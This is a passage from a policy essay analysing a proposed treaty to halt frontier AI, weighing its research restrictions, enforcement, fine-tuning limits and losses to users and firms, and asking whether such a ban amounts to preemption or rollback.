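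The draft's restrictions on research would undo more. They cover research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training methods that work across scattered computers, more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. Some of this research would be allowed under supervision, but governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing any research that the technical body prohibited. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

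To enforce these rules, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in former AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. They cite a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, which suggests that governments could pay researchers to change fields.

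The draft's restrictions would affect thousands of researchers, whereas a ban on all AI would affect a billion people. Still, these researchers would have to give up their current work, and some their careers. Nothing similar happened when governments banned the cloning of children, because hardly anyone was working on it. The restrictions could also slow progress in other electronics, since phone chips are made with some of the same processes.

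### Better results from existing models

A rule about training does not apply to a model that has finished training, and people can often make such a model more capable. They can let it reason for longer before it answers, give it tools such as a web browser, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of a particular task.

Some evidence suggests that existing models have room to improve in this way. CFA UK, summarising research on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reports that the tool's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth even when new models came out, which suggests that people were gradually giving the tool more freedom. Anthropic found that these stretches later shortened somewhat. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks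 doubled, while the average number of times people stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also released new models during those months, so better use explains only part of the gain.

Scher and colleagues would limit further training of older models to 10^23 operations, which would prevent large changes but allow ordinary fine-tuning. By their figures, 16 H100s can carry out 10^22 operations in about a week, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could reach the limit in about ten weeks. They would also restrict research into better ways of running models, but their definition of training methods leaves out prompting, so users could keep finding better prompts for existing models.

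*The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion article, argues that a pause is already too late because Chinese hackers have used a published model to attack Taiwanese government websites. If so, a ban on new models would leave an existing danger in place, but it still would not be a rollback. Governments would be rolling something back only if they tried to stop people from using existing models for such attacks.

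A ban might eventually have to restrict how existing models are used. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on training are no longer enough once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. Anthropic's figures for 2026, if they are even roughly right, make that judgement harder to defend. Monitoring how laboratories use their models would probably be manageable, but monitoring everyone's use would be much more intrusive and would reach ordinary customers.

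### What users would lose

Under a ban on future systems, people who use AI now would keep their present service but lose the improvements they expected. Contract law makes a similar distinction between money spent in reliance on a contract and the benefit the contract promised. If a builder fails to finish a house, the customer may have lost the deposit on a removal van, and has also lost the benefit of the finished house. Courts may compensate for either loss.

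Losing an expected benefit can be worse than losing an existing one. A patient whose disease has no treatment might lose far more from a delay in medical research than most people would lose if their chatbot disappeared. But premises 3 and 4 are about how hard it is to remove something people have arranged their lives around, and nobody has arranged their life around a cure that does not exist. Users who miss out on better models would not have to retrain staff, rebuild software or go back to older methods.

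A ban on future AI systems would also hurt firms that had already planned around them. Suppose a company stopped hiring junior programmers in 2026 because it expected better AI agents to replace them by 2028. If a ban kept those agents from arriving, the company would be short of staff. It could start hiring again, so this loss is usually easier to repair than the loss of a system the company already runs on.

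A ban could also affect present services indirectly. OpenAI expects to spend more than it earns for several years, and investors cover the difference partly because they expect better models. If they stopped investing, the company might raise prices or offer less for free. Lower training costs would reduce that pressure, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger. Existing models would also become dated, though companies could connect them to current information and make small updates within the treaty's limit.

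### Preemption for the public, rollback for the industry

Whether a frontier ban is preemptive depends on which of its provisions one looks at.

| What a ban might do | What exists already | Preemption or rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid superintelligence, or models well beyond today's best | Plans and investment | Preemption |
| Forbid new training runs of a size that companies already carry out | The practice, and finished models that stay in use | Preemption for each new model, rollback of the practice |
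| Put existing chips under inspection | Chips that companies own and use | Regulation, and rollback if inspectors switch them off |
| End general AI research and its publication | A profession | Rollback |
| End AI-led research inside laboratories | About a quarter of Anthropic's research, by its own count | Rollback |
| Limit fine-tuning or other uses of existing models | Products and habits | Rollback of a use |

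Scher and colleagues cite the blinding laser protocol as a precedent for the basic promise not to build superintelligence. For setting a training limit below what companies already do, they cite two treaties that removed weapons governments had already built and relied on. The naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each under the 1991 START treaty.

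Premise 5 is therefore partly true of the strictest proposals. They would take little from the public directly, but they would end work that researchers do now and restrict equipment that companies already own. A simple ban on superintelligence would avoid most of this at first, but it would be harder to enforce, because regulators would have to recognise the forbidden system without controlling the chips and research that lead to it.
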